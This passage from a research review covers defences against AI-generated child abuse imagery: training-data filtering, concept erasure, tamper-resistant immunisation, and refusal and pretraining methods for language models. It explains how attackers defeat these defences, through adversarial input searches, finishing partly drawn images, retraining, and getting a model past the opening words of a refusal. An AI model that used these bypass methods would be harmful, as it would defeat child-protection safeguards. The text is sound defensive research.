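|---|---|---|
| "playground" | No significant change | Raters were much less confident that they saw a playground |
| "mother" | Easier to recognise, but looked 12.5 years older | Looked 8.8 years older and more often resembled a painting or other artwork |
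| "woman" | No significant change | More often resembled a painting or other artwork |

The researchers' explanation for the playgrounds is convincing. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and a face on a playground usually belongs to a child, so the filter would have removed most of the playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, probably including enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

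According to Koltermann, the unfiltered models often drew mothers holding babies. After filtering, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the mothers also looked older. Young mothers are probably more likely than older ones to be pictured with a small child, so the filter would have removed more images of them. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings in the filtered models' pictures, but did not measure this.

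These changes might have come from the filter's many false positives. To check, Creţu and colleagues trained two more models with stricter filters that wrongly removed far fewer pictures. With LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older and the pictures of women returned to a normal style. But with CC3M, the mothers still looked much older, and new problems appeared, including fewer playgrounds, which is odd given that the stricter filter removed fewer harmless pictures. The researchers trained only one model for each filter and dataset, so some of these smaller effects may be chance differences between training runs.

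The side effects bear on the third premise, that developers can withhold an ability without losing much legitimate use. Apart from the loss of pictures of children, the damage in these models was modest and limited to a few subjects. The researchers expect a larger dataset to make playgrounds easier to draw, because more examples would survive the filter. They do not expect it to correct the age of mothers, because the filter would still remove a larger share of younger mothers than older ones. A developer who checked only an overall quality score would probably miss these side effects.

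### Would the result hold for a commercial model?

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives "limited protection" to closed-weight models and "no protection" to open-weight ones. Their models were much smaller than commercial models, which can learn from billions of pictures. They argue that this difference in scale makes filtering look more effective than it would be in practice. At a given detection rate, more pictures of children remain in a larger dataset, and a larger model is better at combining what it has learned.

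The paper's results fit this argument, since the model trained on filtered LAION-Face, with 519,000 leftover pictures of children, needed fewer attempts than the one trained on filtered CC3M, with 9,800. But children also made up a larger share of the filtered LAION-Face data, about 2.1% compared with 0.6% for CC3M, so the comparison can't show whether the number of leftover pictures matters more than their share. The earlier experiments with hair colour and glasses didn't resolve this either.

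The researchers tested only fairly leaky filters, and did not train a model with 99% or 99.9% of the pictures of children removed. At 99.9%, only about 160 would remain in CC3M. Models seem to need a minimum number of examples before they can combine two concepts, so a much better filter might prevent the combination completely. The team that trained GLIDE without pictures of people could not get it to draw a person, which suggests that thorough filtering can stop someone who only types prompts.

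Kale and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in a 2026 paper, are somewhat more hopeful than Creţu and colleagues and think that partial cleaning "may be effective, though the bar is high". The two positions are compatible, because Creţu and colleagues accept that automatic filters may one day remove enough pictures to prevent direct misuse. They suggest studying which pictures of children give a model the harmful ability. If distant figures in a crowd contribute little, for instance, developers could focus detectors on the pictures that contribute more. Neither team has repeated the experiment with a large model or a much better filter.

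### Glasses as a substitute for sexual content

The choice of proxy may make filtering look weaker than it is. Many children wear glasses, so some of the 9,800 children left in CC3M probably did. The filtered model may therefore have learned from direct examples of the target, whereas a developer who removes known abuse images tries to leave none. Glasses also change only a small part of a picture. The raters mostly saw the faces of clothed children, so the results provide little evidence about bodies, poses, or pictures that hide the face.

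For these reasons, the absolute numbers should not be applied to abuse images, and they do not imply that a filtered commercial model would produce one within 12 attempts. The relative change is more likely to carry over, because filtering mainly weakened the model's ability to depict children, which is needed whatever the child is combined with. Suppose an unfiltered model produced some harmful combination in 1% of attempts. If filtering again removed three-quarters of the successes, the rate would fall to 0.25% and the attempts needed would rise from 299 to about 1,200. That would be a real obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand, but a minor one for someone running them automatically.

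Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm how well the proxy represents abuse material, because testing this would be illegal. Other researchers have the same problem. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, follows Creţu and colleagues in using a harmless proxy, the apparent age of the people a model was trained to draw. It also cites Creţu and colleagues' experiment as evidence that further training can restore what data cleaning removed. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) avoids producing any pictures by examining a model's internal responses.

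### Filtering alongside other defences

The experiment tested filtering alone, which is how a developer following a recommendation about training data might use it. But a closed service also checks prompts and pictures and can suspend accounts, which makes further attempts riskier for the attacker.

A hypothetical service notices 30% of harmful attempts, and each time it blocks the picture and immediately closes the account. If each attempt on an unfiltered model succeeds 78% of the time, an offender has about a 65% chance of getting a picture before losing the account. If filtering lowers the success rate to 23%, that chance falls to about 35%. Filtering nearly halves the number of offenders who succeed with their first account, although it adds only 10 to the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders would reduce this benefit by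 opening new accounts, and they leave the combined effect of several defences to future research.

"Limited protection" is a fair description for closed-weight models, though that protection could still be worth having. "No protection" for open-weight models overstates the evidence if it is meant to cover every user. Someone who downloads a filtered model and never trains it further faces the same obstacles as a person typing prompts into a closed one. Kamachee and colleagues argue that many people give up when misuse becomes even slightly harder, but the experiment tested what a capable attacker can do, not whether ordinary users would give up. Creţu and colleagues think this is the right standard because offenders already break the law, use sophisticated tools and work together. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes these pictures harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a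 determined user".

### How this fits with the Stable Diffusion record

This result seems to conflict with the record of Stable Diffusion version 2, which people used far less for explicit pictures than the unfiltered version 1. Both findings can be true, because the experiment tested whether someone who tries can get a particular picture, while the Stable Diffusion figures measured what many people chose to do when an unfiltered model was also available. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers later got explicit pictures from version 2 models, so the filtering had not removed the ability completely.

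Few people modified version 2 for sexual content, and the experiment makes it less plausible that this was because doing so was technically very difficult. A model that can learn a completely new character through further training can probably also relearn adult nudity. Version 2's unpopularity and the availability of version 1 are therefore more likely explanations.

The experiment does not settle whether developers should remove children or sexual content, but two of its results favour removing sexual content. Removing children made no measurable difference when an attacker already had pictures of a particular child. It also changed how the models drew mothers and playgrounds, and removing sexual content would probably affect those images less. A direct comparison would require models matched in the same way, one trained without sexual content and the other without children, and a lawful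 proxy for images that combine the two. Creţu has called for better proxies, and for companies to publish tests of the safeguards they already use.

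## Removing an ability from a model that already has it

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the image generators already trained on it. The developer of such a model can withdraw it, add filters, retrain it on cleaner data, or try to change its weights so that it loses the harmful ability.

Retraining is the most thorough of these remedies short of withdrawal, and the most expensive. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion version 2 on filtered data, which took 150,000 processor-hours according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). A single processor would need about 17 years. Kale and colleagues add that someone other than the developer may discover the problem and may struggle to get the developer to retrain the model. Editing the weights takes far less computing, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

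### Exact unlearning and approximate erasure

Suppose a training procedure A turns a dataset D into a model A(D), and the developer later learns that a set of pictures S should never have been in D. Exact unlearning gives a model that is statistically indistinguishable from

A(D ∖ S),

the model that the same procedure would have produced without S. The comparison is statistical because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Training again without S achieves this by definition.

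Approximate methods change the weights until the model stops producing the unwanted content in tests. They do not prove that the content has stopped influencing the model. Concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, is one such method.

Kale and colleagues argue that abuse material calls for exact unlearning, which strictly guarantees that the images have no effect on what the model produces. The case is strongest for the children in the pictures, whose likeness a model may have learned. But exact unlearning would not necessarily remove the ability to make abuse images, because a model can combine things it learned from lawful pictures. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. A model that has unlearned every picture of Superman may still produce an image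 of him when asked for a man in blue tights and a red cape. Removing the ability as well as the victims' images therefore requires more than exact unlearning.

### How one erasure method works

Gandikota and colleagues erase a concept using only its name. They start with two copies of a trained diffusion model. One copy, with weights θ*, stays frozen. The other, with weights θ, begins identical and changes during the procedure. Its training target is

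ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)].

Here x_t is a partly noisy picture at step t, and c is the text that names the concept. ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) is the frozen model's prediction of the noise when it receives that text, and ε_θ*(x_t, t) is its prediction without text, called the unconditioned prediction. The number η sets the strength of the erasure. The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side.

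One update goes as follows:

1. The changing model starts to draw the concept from its name and stops partway, which gives x_t.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in x_t twice, with the name and without it.
3. The software subtracts the second prediction from the first. The difference, in square brackets above, is what the name contributes to the picture.
4. It multiplies that difference by η and subtracts it from the unconditioned prediction.
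5. It adjusts θ slightly so that the changing model, given the name, predicts something closer to the result.

Suppose that, for a single value in the picture, the frozen model predicts 0.5 without the name and 0.8 with it, so the name contributes 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the update pulls the prediction from 0.8 down past the unconditioned 0.5, towards 0.2. With η = 0, the target would be 0.5, and the model would learn to ignore the name.

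The formula follows from a goal about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want the edited model to produce a picture x with a probability proportional to

P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η,

where P_θ*(x) is the original model's probability of producing x, and P_θ*(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept. Pictures that clearly show the concept become rarer relative to the rest. Bayes' rule and a standard link between noise predictions and probabilities turn this division into the subtraction in the training target.

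Because the method needs no pictures, a developer could apply it without possessing abuse material. But its first step makes the model begin to generate an image of whatever the developer names, so a developer who named abuse would be taking a legal risk. Naming nudity instead avoids that risk but also removes the model's ability to generate lawful adult images.

Which weights to change also depends on what is being removed. Cross-attention weights connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Changing only these removes an artist's style when a prompt names the artist, and barely changes other styles. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other weights instead, because a model can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

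### What the method removed

The researchers tested the nudity erasure on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of requests that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original Stable Diffusion model produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2, trained on filtered data, produced 417, and the model with nudity erased produced 134. The quick edit did better on this test than an expensive training run, but version 2's filter was imperfect and the test included no attempts to defeat the erasure.

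Stronger erasure removed more nudity but did more damage to the models' other output. The researchers measured this damage by prompting each model for images of ordinary objects and checking whether a classifier recognised the objects.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The strongest setting removed about half of the nudity that the weakest setting left, and did nearly five times as much damage to other objects.

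The method was less reliable with whole classes of objects. Across ten objects, the classifier's recognition of the erased one fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. The method worked least well on churches, which the classifier still recognised 54.2% of the time because the edit had mostly removed crosses and left the buildings.

Erasure can also leave a concept available under another name while damaging related concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?*, a 2025 benchmark study, tested several methods, including that of Gandikota and colleagues and a more aggressive one called Receler, by erasing "cat" and checking what the models could still draw.

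| Requested animal | Original model | Gandikota and colleagues | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (erased) | 100% | 14% | 5% |
| Kitten | 100% | 29% | 2% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% | 14% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% | 12% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% | 27% |

The milder method failed to remove nearly half of the British Shorthairs, a breed of cat. The aggressive method removed them, but it also removed most of the tigers. Neither method affected houses or hot air balloons. Removing a model's ability to depict children would probably force a similar choice, in which the developer either leaves some ability to depict older teenagers or damages the model's pictures of young adults.

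*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of the field, attributes such problems to entanglement. A model does not store each concept in its own place, so an edit aimed at one breed of dog can weaken dogs in general. Several newer methods try to limit this damage:

- *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erases a concept across many settings, actions and backgrounds, so that training can separate the concept from whatever happens to surround it.
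- *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) builds a list of harmless things that appear in pictures of the target and trains the model to keep them.
- Li, Xiong and colleagues, in *Beyond Text Prompts*, guide erasure with pictures as well as words, because words alone often leave part of the concept behind and a crude use of pictures removes too much.

Both 2026 papers report better erasure and less damage than earlier methods. When researchers filtered children out of training data, mothers and playgrounds changed too. The second approach might have helped with this, though its published tests do not cover that case.

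### Erasing only the combination

For child protection, the ideal edit would leave a model able to draw a family picnic and, if the developer allows it, a nude adult, but unable to draw a sexualised child. Nie and colleagues were the first to define this as a separate problem. Their example is underage drinking, which combines "kids" and "wine", two concepts that are harmless separately.

Erasing one phrase is not enough, because "boys drink beer" expresses the same theme as "kids drink wine". The COGFD method therefore starts with two language models. One generates phrases with the same meaning, along with narrower versions, and splits each phrase into its parts. The other checks the logic and flags errors for correction. Together they produce a map of the combinations to erase and the single concepts to keep.

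The second stage changes the image generator. Diffusion models settle the large shapes of a picture in the first, noisiest steps and fill in details later. Nie and colleagues let D(p) be the total squared difference between the edited and original models' noise predictions for a prompt p over those early steps. For a combination m made of concepts c₁ to c_k, training minimises

α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(c_k)),

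where α, between 0 and 1, balances the two goals. The first term shrinks as the edited model departs from the original on the combination. The second grows if it departs from the original on any single concept. Each update therefore pushes the model away from its old way of drawing "kids drink wine" while holding "kids" and "wine" in place.

Nie and colleagues tested the edit with an automatic score for how well a picture matches its text. The score for erased combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for their separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. When they removed the step that splits combinations into parts, the score for the parts fell to 25.0, so that step prevents much of the damage to the parts.

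In another test, the edit erased combinations of an object and a painting style, such as cats in a sketch style. A classifier still recognised the object in other styles 93.7% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the original model. The figure was 47.5% for the method of Gandikota and colleagues, which was not designed for combinations.

The test closest to child protection used ten harmful themes, five of them about minors: drinking, smoking, driving, labour and using weapons. For each theme, the researchers gave the method one combination, then asked the edited model for 99 others and had people judge the pictures. With COGFD, the model produced fewer harmful pictures on every theme than with any of five other methods. This is encouraging because developers can't list every phrasing. However, none of the themes was sexual, and a cigarette or a glass of wine is a much smaller part of a picture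 than a naked body.

According to the survey, COGFD depends heavily on the language models' reasoning and may inherit their biases. To apply it to abuse imagery, a developer would also need language models that will describe variations of such imagery, which most are trained to refuse.

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) builds on this work. Its method looks for the units in the network that matter most for a combination of concepts, such as "child drinking beer", and changes mainly those. The paper reports that models edited with earlier methods remain vulnerable to attack and lose image quality.

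*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) presents an even newer method that handles prompts mentioning several things. If "car" is erased and a user requests a yellow car and a green tree, older methods may leave the car in or turn the tree yellow. The new method avoids both errors, but it works during image generation and doesn't change the weights, so anyone running an open-weight model could omit it, as they could a filter.

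The main advantage of erasing a combination is that the edited model can still draw each part well. This is also a weakness, because someone who retrains the model has to restore only the connection between the parts. That may be easier than restoring a concept the model can no longer draw at all. Nie and colleagues tested the edit mainly with prompts, so it remains unclear how well it holds up under retraining.

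### How erased concepts come back

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not circumvent their erasure method even with access to the model's weights. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later joined Lu, Kriplani and colleagues on *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which found otherwise. The paper tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three painting styles. It distinguishes avoidance, in which the concept's name no longer leads the model to the concept, from removal, in which the model can no longer draw the concept however someone asks.

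A model that has lost a concept and a model that avoids it look the same when given an ordinary prompt, because both draw something else. So the researchers also ran a program that searched for unusual inputs that might bring the concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and how often it recognised unrelated ones. The unedited model scored about 78% on the target concepts.

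| Erasure method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, cross-attention weights | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Gandikota and colleagues, other weights | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Training the model directly to fail at the concept | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| Erasing the concept along with inputs found by attacking the model | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

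All four methods would pass a test that used only ordinary prompts. In Lu and colleagues' results, the search recovered most of what the first method had supposedly erased. The last two resisted it much better but did far more damage to unrelated concepts. Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic and write that existing methods can suppress sexual content without significantly affecting a model's other abilities. That may be true of the milder methods, but they were less resistant to the search.

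Erased concepts also returned when the model was given a partly drawn picture. Lu and colleagues had the original model begin a picture and the edited model finish it. When the original model did the first fifth of the drawing steps, models edited with the method in the last row produced the erased concept 21.2% of the time, so the method had not fully removed the concept even though it had held up against unusual inputs. Even the method in the third row sometimes failed, and in one case the researchers recovered a church that their input search had missed. These results matter for image editing, where the user supplies most of the picture. A developer who tests an edited model only with typed prompts may badly overestimate how safe it is for that use.

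Erasure can also interfere with other safeguards. Some services steer a model away from harmful content by giving it a list of words to avoid when it generates an image. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this fails after erasure, which trains the model to ignore those words. The researchers restored the steering by replacing the words with a representation of the concept that they recovered from the erased model itself, which shows that erasure had not fully removed the concept.

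Retraining is the most serious threat to open-weight models, and ordinary erasure does almost nothing to protect against it. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) erased Van Gogh's style using the method of Gandikota and colleagues, then retrained the model on pictures in that style, which quickly came back. They concluded that, for an attacker, retraining the erased model was essentially the same as retraining a normal one. The experiment with a new cartoon character showed that a model that has never seen a concept also learns it easily, but retraining an erased model may take even less effort.

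### Models that resist retraining

Tamper resistance is how hard it is to restore a removed ability by changing a model's weights. Kale and colleagues trace one approach to a 2023 proposal for "self-destructing" classifiers. These get worse when someone fine-tunes them for a particular harmful task, so an offender who tried to retrain one would break it.

Developers can build this kind of resistance by rehearsing the attack. Let H(θ) be a model's error on harmful pictures, so that an attacker wants H to be low. One step of retraining changes the weights from θ to θ − α∇H(θ), where ∇H(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and α is the size of the step. The developer looks for starting weights that make

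H(θ − α∇H(θ))

as large as possible, which means that the model is still bad at the harmful task after the attacker has trained it. An earlier method called IMMA works roughly like this, repeating the rehearsal many times. It blocks retraining well, but Abdalla and colleagues found that it also damaged harmless pictures and made the model poor at learning harmless things. That is a serious cost for people who fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons.

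GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues developed, alternates two kinds of update. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves the model's general ability. The other, which they call immunisation, minimises

−(error on harmful pictures) + β · (distance between the model's inner activity and random noise).

The first part makes the model worse at predicting the noise in harmful pictures. This would be fragile on its own, because the model's inner layers can still carry the information needed for good predictions, and a little retraining could reconnect them to the output. The second part therefore scrambles the inner layers when the model processes harmful material, since information lost there cannot reappear in the output. β sets how much weight the scrambling gets.

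The researchers tested GIFT on an early Stable Diffusion model using 26 objects, ten painting styles and pornographic images. They used one set of pictures to immunise the model and a separate set to attack it, then compared the results with those for IMMA, ordinary erasure and an unprotected model.

With objects, GIFT blocked relearning about as well as IMMA by one measure and somewhat less well by another, but it better preserved the model's other abilities. For example, a model immunised with GIFT against a toy tortoise could still learn to draw a particular bass guitar. Scores on harmless objects stayed close to the unprotected model's with GIFT but were much lower with IMMA.

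With painting styles, the immunised model produced only noise early in the attack. Later it began to copy the attacker's pictures, but it could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat in Van Gogh's style. This limit would matter a lot for abuse imagery, because an offender already has the pictures used for retraining and wants new ones. Still, the copying shows that the model's resistance weakened as the attack went on.

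After retraining on pornography, the immunised model produced noisy or failed pictures, but it could still learn harmless subjects. Abdalla and colleagues illustrate this with sample pictures. A further round of training on ordinary scenes made the model better at harmless pictures and, unexpectedly, more resistant to the harmful ones, which they have not explained. GIFT also resisted a second kind of retraining, in which the attacker trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. Offenders often use add-ons, and Kale and colleagues list protection against them as a gap in the research.

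These are the best results described here for a model that must resist retraining and remain useful, but they come from one small, old model, with one concept immunised at a time. Abdalla and colleagues warn that the method may worsen safe pictures that resemble unsafe ones, and that future attacks may defeat it. Abdalla and a colleague, Sarah Adel Bargal, also worked on the later experiment that filtered children out of training data, but it did not combine filtering with immunisation.

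### The missing examples

GIFT and many other methods that resist retraining need a representative set of harmful pictures. A developer who wants to remove a painting style can generate the examples, but the law generally prohibits both generating abuse material and training on existing material. Methods that need only a concept's name avoid this problem, but the best known of them stops working as soon as someone retrains the model.

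One workaround is to immunise a model against relearning adult pornography, which is lawful to hold in many countries. If the model cannot relearn nudity, it should also be much harder to retrain for sexual images of children. This seems the most practical option for a general-purpose model, but it would stop adults from adapting the model for lawful sexual images, and it might not cover abuse images that contain no nudity.

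A more precise defence would let people fine-tune a model on children or on adult content, but not on both. Kale and colleagues describe this approach as largely unexplored. It is also hard in principle, because an attacker could train on one subject first and the other afterwards, and each round would look harmless. The defence would have to make the second round fail because of the first.

Hotlines and police forces can lawfully hold abuse material, so Kale and colleagues suggest that developers work with them under tightly controlled access. But police may lack the money or expertise, and hotlines may not generate new material to check whether a defence worked. Kale and colleagues also want new methods that need no harmful examples. Until those exist, a developer can immunise a model against a lawful substitute and hope that the protection carries over to abuse material.

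### What this offers open-weight models today

Few developers appear to use these techniques. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of unlearning or resistance to tampering in the published reports on any of the ten video model families they examined, though some developers may do this work without reporting it. Researchers developed the methods mostly on image generators, but Kamachee and colleagues say the same algorithms work for video models.

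Editing a model already in circulation affects only new downloads. Erasing nudity from a model before its first release takes few resources and would reduce how much of it a casual user gets from typed prompts, by about five-sixths in Gandikota and colleagues' test. It would do little against someone who retrains the model. Immunisation might slow that person down, but published evidence does not yet show how long it would hold on a large modern model against a skilled attacker who knows about the defence.

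Erasure is more useful inside a closed service, where it reduces the number of harmful images that reach the output filter. If the filter missed one image in ten, users would see about 80 of the original model's 796 explicit images and about 13 of the erased model's 134. The developer can also repeat the edit when someone finds a new way to bring the concept back.

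## Language models: what they read and what they learn to refuse

The developer of an image generator can try to completely remove its ability to make abuse images. A language model is harder to limit in this way because it can combine whatever it has learned about children, sex and deception, and because many people need its help with those subjects, sometimes with all three at once.

People who want to harm children can misuse a language model by asking for stories or role-play that sexualise a child. This writing isn't CSAM, a term that covers only imagery, but developers train models to refuse it too. People can also ask for messages that would help an adult win a child's trust or extort a child, or for code, for instance to alter or distribute abuse images.

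Protective uses draw on much of the same knowledge as harmful ones. A survivor may want help writing about what happened. A parent may ask how groomers approach children, a teacher may be preparing a lesson on online blackmail, and a moderator may want a model to judge whether a conversation is becoming abusive. An offender could use a parents' guide that warns how adults isolate a child from friends as instructions. Deleting every document about abuse from the training data would take help away from the people a developer wants to protect, so much of the research on text concerns what should replace harmful documents.

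### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed what small language models read during pretraining. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. The method has five parts:

1. **Scoring.** A language model rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers used 10,000 rated examples to train a small classifier, and had another language model rate the pages as well. They kept the higher of the two scores, so that fewer harmful pages slipped through.
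2. **Rephrasing.** For pages that scored 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that explain why the subject is sensitive, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what lynching was.
3. **Refusals.** The worst pages, with scores of 4 and 5, became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, gives the reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative.
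4. **Moral education.** A language model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is harmful.
5. **Tags.** The researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text and never in safe text, so the model learned to expect the marker near harmful content.

A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses the marker while the model writes a reply. It keeps several possible continuations and, for each continuation y, computes p_θ(marker | y), the probability that the marker would come next. It discards the half for which this probability is highest, then picks the most likely continuation from the rest.

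After pretraining, every model received the same further training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because earlier work had found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| What the model read in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
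|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Rephrased text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Tags added as well, with Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had no examples of how to respond to harmful material. Filtering clearly did not help on this test, but a five-point difference between two small models is weak evidence that it does damage.

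Before the mathematics training, the models looked similar. Maini and colleagues describe all the models' success rates as near zero, but they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies that it started at about 10%. A developer who stopped testing then would have seen little benefit from changing the pretraining data. The timing of the tags also mattered. When the researchers introduced them only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

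For an open-weight model, 20.0% is a better guide than 8.4%, because Safe Beam Search is a way of running the model, not part of its weights, and a user could leave it out as easily as a filter. The mathematics problems were also a milder test than deliberate retraining on harmful text.

The experiment did not measure child safety. The refusal dialogues covered "sexual or adult content", malware, fraud and other harms, but child abuse is not among the listed categories, and the success rates come from general tests of harmful requests. The approach could still apply to child safety. For example, a developer could turn a forum post that boasts about grooming into an article that teaches parents to recognise it, keeping the useful facts and dropping the encouragement.

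Broad training in refusal might also make a model turn away people who need help. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, but the test was not about abuse. Another model sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. Maini and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness in their results section, but mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

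*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the general idea of adding text instead of only removing it. It found that synthetic documents written to encourage good behaviour complemented later safety training and only marginally affected the model's general abilities. Developers can mix such documents into their existing data without a new training algorithm, so they are more likely to adopt the method.

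### What refusal training changes

Most of the protection in a commercial chatbot comes from refusal training, which follows pretraining. In the simplest version, the developer collects harmful requests, writes a good refusal for each, and fine-tunes the model to minimise the average of −log p_θ(refusal | request).

Another common method, direct preference optimisation, compares two replies to the same request x. The better reply, y⁺, might be a refusal, and the worse one, y⁻, a harmful answer. Training minimises

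−log σ(β [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]).

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the model made before this training, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from it. The quantity falls when the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to refuse and less likely to give the harmful answer.

Neither formula rewards the model for losing the knowledge behind the harmful answer. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful reply to some request from 60% to 1%. The knowledge behind that reply may still be in the model's weights, and an unusual prompt or a little more training can make the reply likely again. Maini and colleagues cite research that found safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. If a reply begins as a refusal, a harmful answer rarely follows, but someone who gets the model past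 those first words may still get the harmful answer.

Refusal does have one great advantage over missing ability, which is that it can depend on context. A model can explain grooming tactics to a parent and still decline to write a message to a child. Developers can also vary the refusals by user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained that model to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom it has flagged as potentially high risk. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks.)

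Developers want models to weigh the circumstances for most sensitive subjects, but their written rules usually allow no exceptions for sexual content involving minors. Anthropic (2026) trains its Claude models to act on the values in a written constitution, which lists generating CSAM among a few things Claude should never do, whatever reason or instruction someone gives.

The rule is absolute because offenders lie about their purpose. If a model's response depends on the stated purpose, an offender can pose as a novelist, a therapist or a police officer and keep improving the story until it works. If no purpose can justify the content, the story makes no difference. The rule also blocks little protective work, because hardly any of that work requires a new sexual description of a child.

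That holds only while the rule stays narrow. "Never write sexual content about a minor" leaves a model plenty of room to help a survivor, but "never discuss child abuse" does not. Even the narrow rule requires judgement about where it applies, for instance when a story never gives a character's age. Although the rule is worded as an absolute, training can only make a model very likely to follow it, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop.

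### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of a language model's training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than training the model to hold back. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents on biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon and some without. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with harmless stand-in questions.

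The filter first compared every document with a list of technical terms written by a language model. More than 90% contained too few of these terms to need a closer look and went straight into the training data. A classifier then checked the rest and separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing that training required. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8% of the main training data.

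The unfiltered model answered 43.6% of the dangerous-biology questions correctly, and a model trained on filtered data answered 33.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. On a harder version of the test, in which the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. General knowledge scores hardly changed, at 44.7% compared with 45.7%.

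O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models, along with unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text, much as immunisation does for image generators.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmless text | Knowledge stayed out | Protection soon failed |
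| Retraining on the dangerous subject | Resisted for much longer | Failed much sooner |
| Putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Retraining and putting the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

The models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the best defences added after training. This is stronger evidence for acting during training than the experiments with image generators, in which a model quickly learned a cartoon character it had never seen. A likely reason for the difference is that a character is a single visual concept, while a scientific field consists of thousands of separate facts.

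O'Brien and colleagues note that even this amount of retraining is not very large in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to start could easily continue. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training material. The biology questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the protection by teaching the models false biology. This had no convincing benefit, and the models' scores went up on some tests. A developer who hoped to mislead offenders with false information would have little reason to trust the method, and might also mislead parents and survivors.

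The failure in the third row occurs because filtering keeps a model from learning certain facts but leaves it able to read and reason, so it can use those facts once someone supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions to test this, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking covered the main weakness of each, but no model withstood the combined attack.

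In a closed service, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. For child protection, the database might include a reference on offenders' coded language, which verified moderators could use but which would be kept out of the model's training data.

### What carries over to child safety

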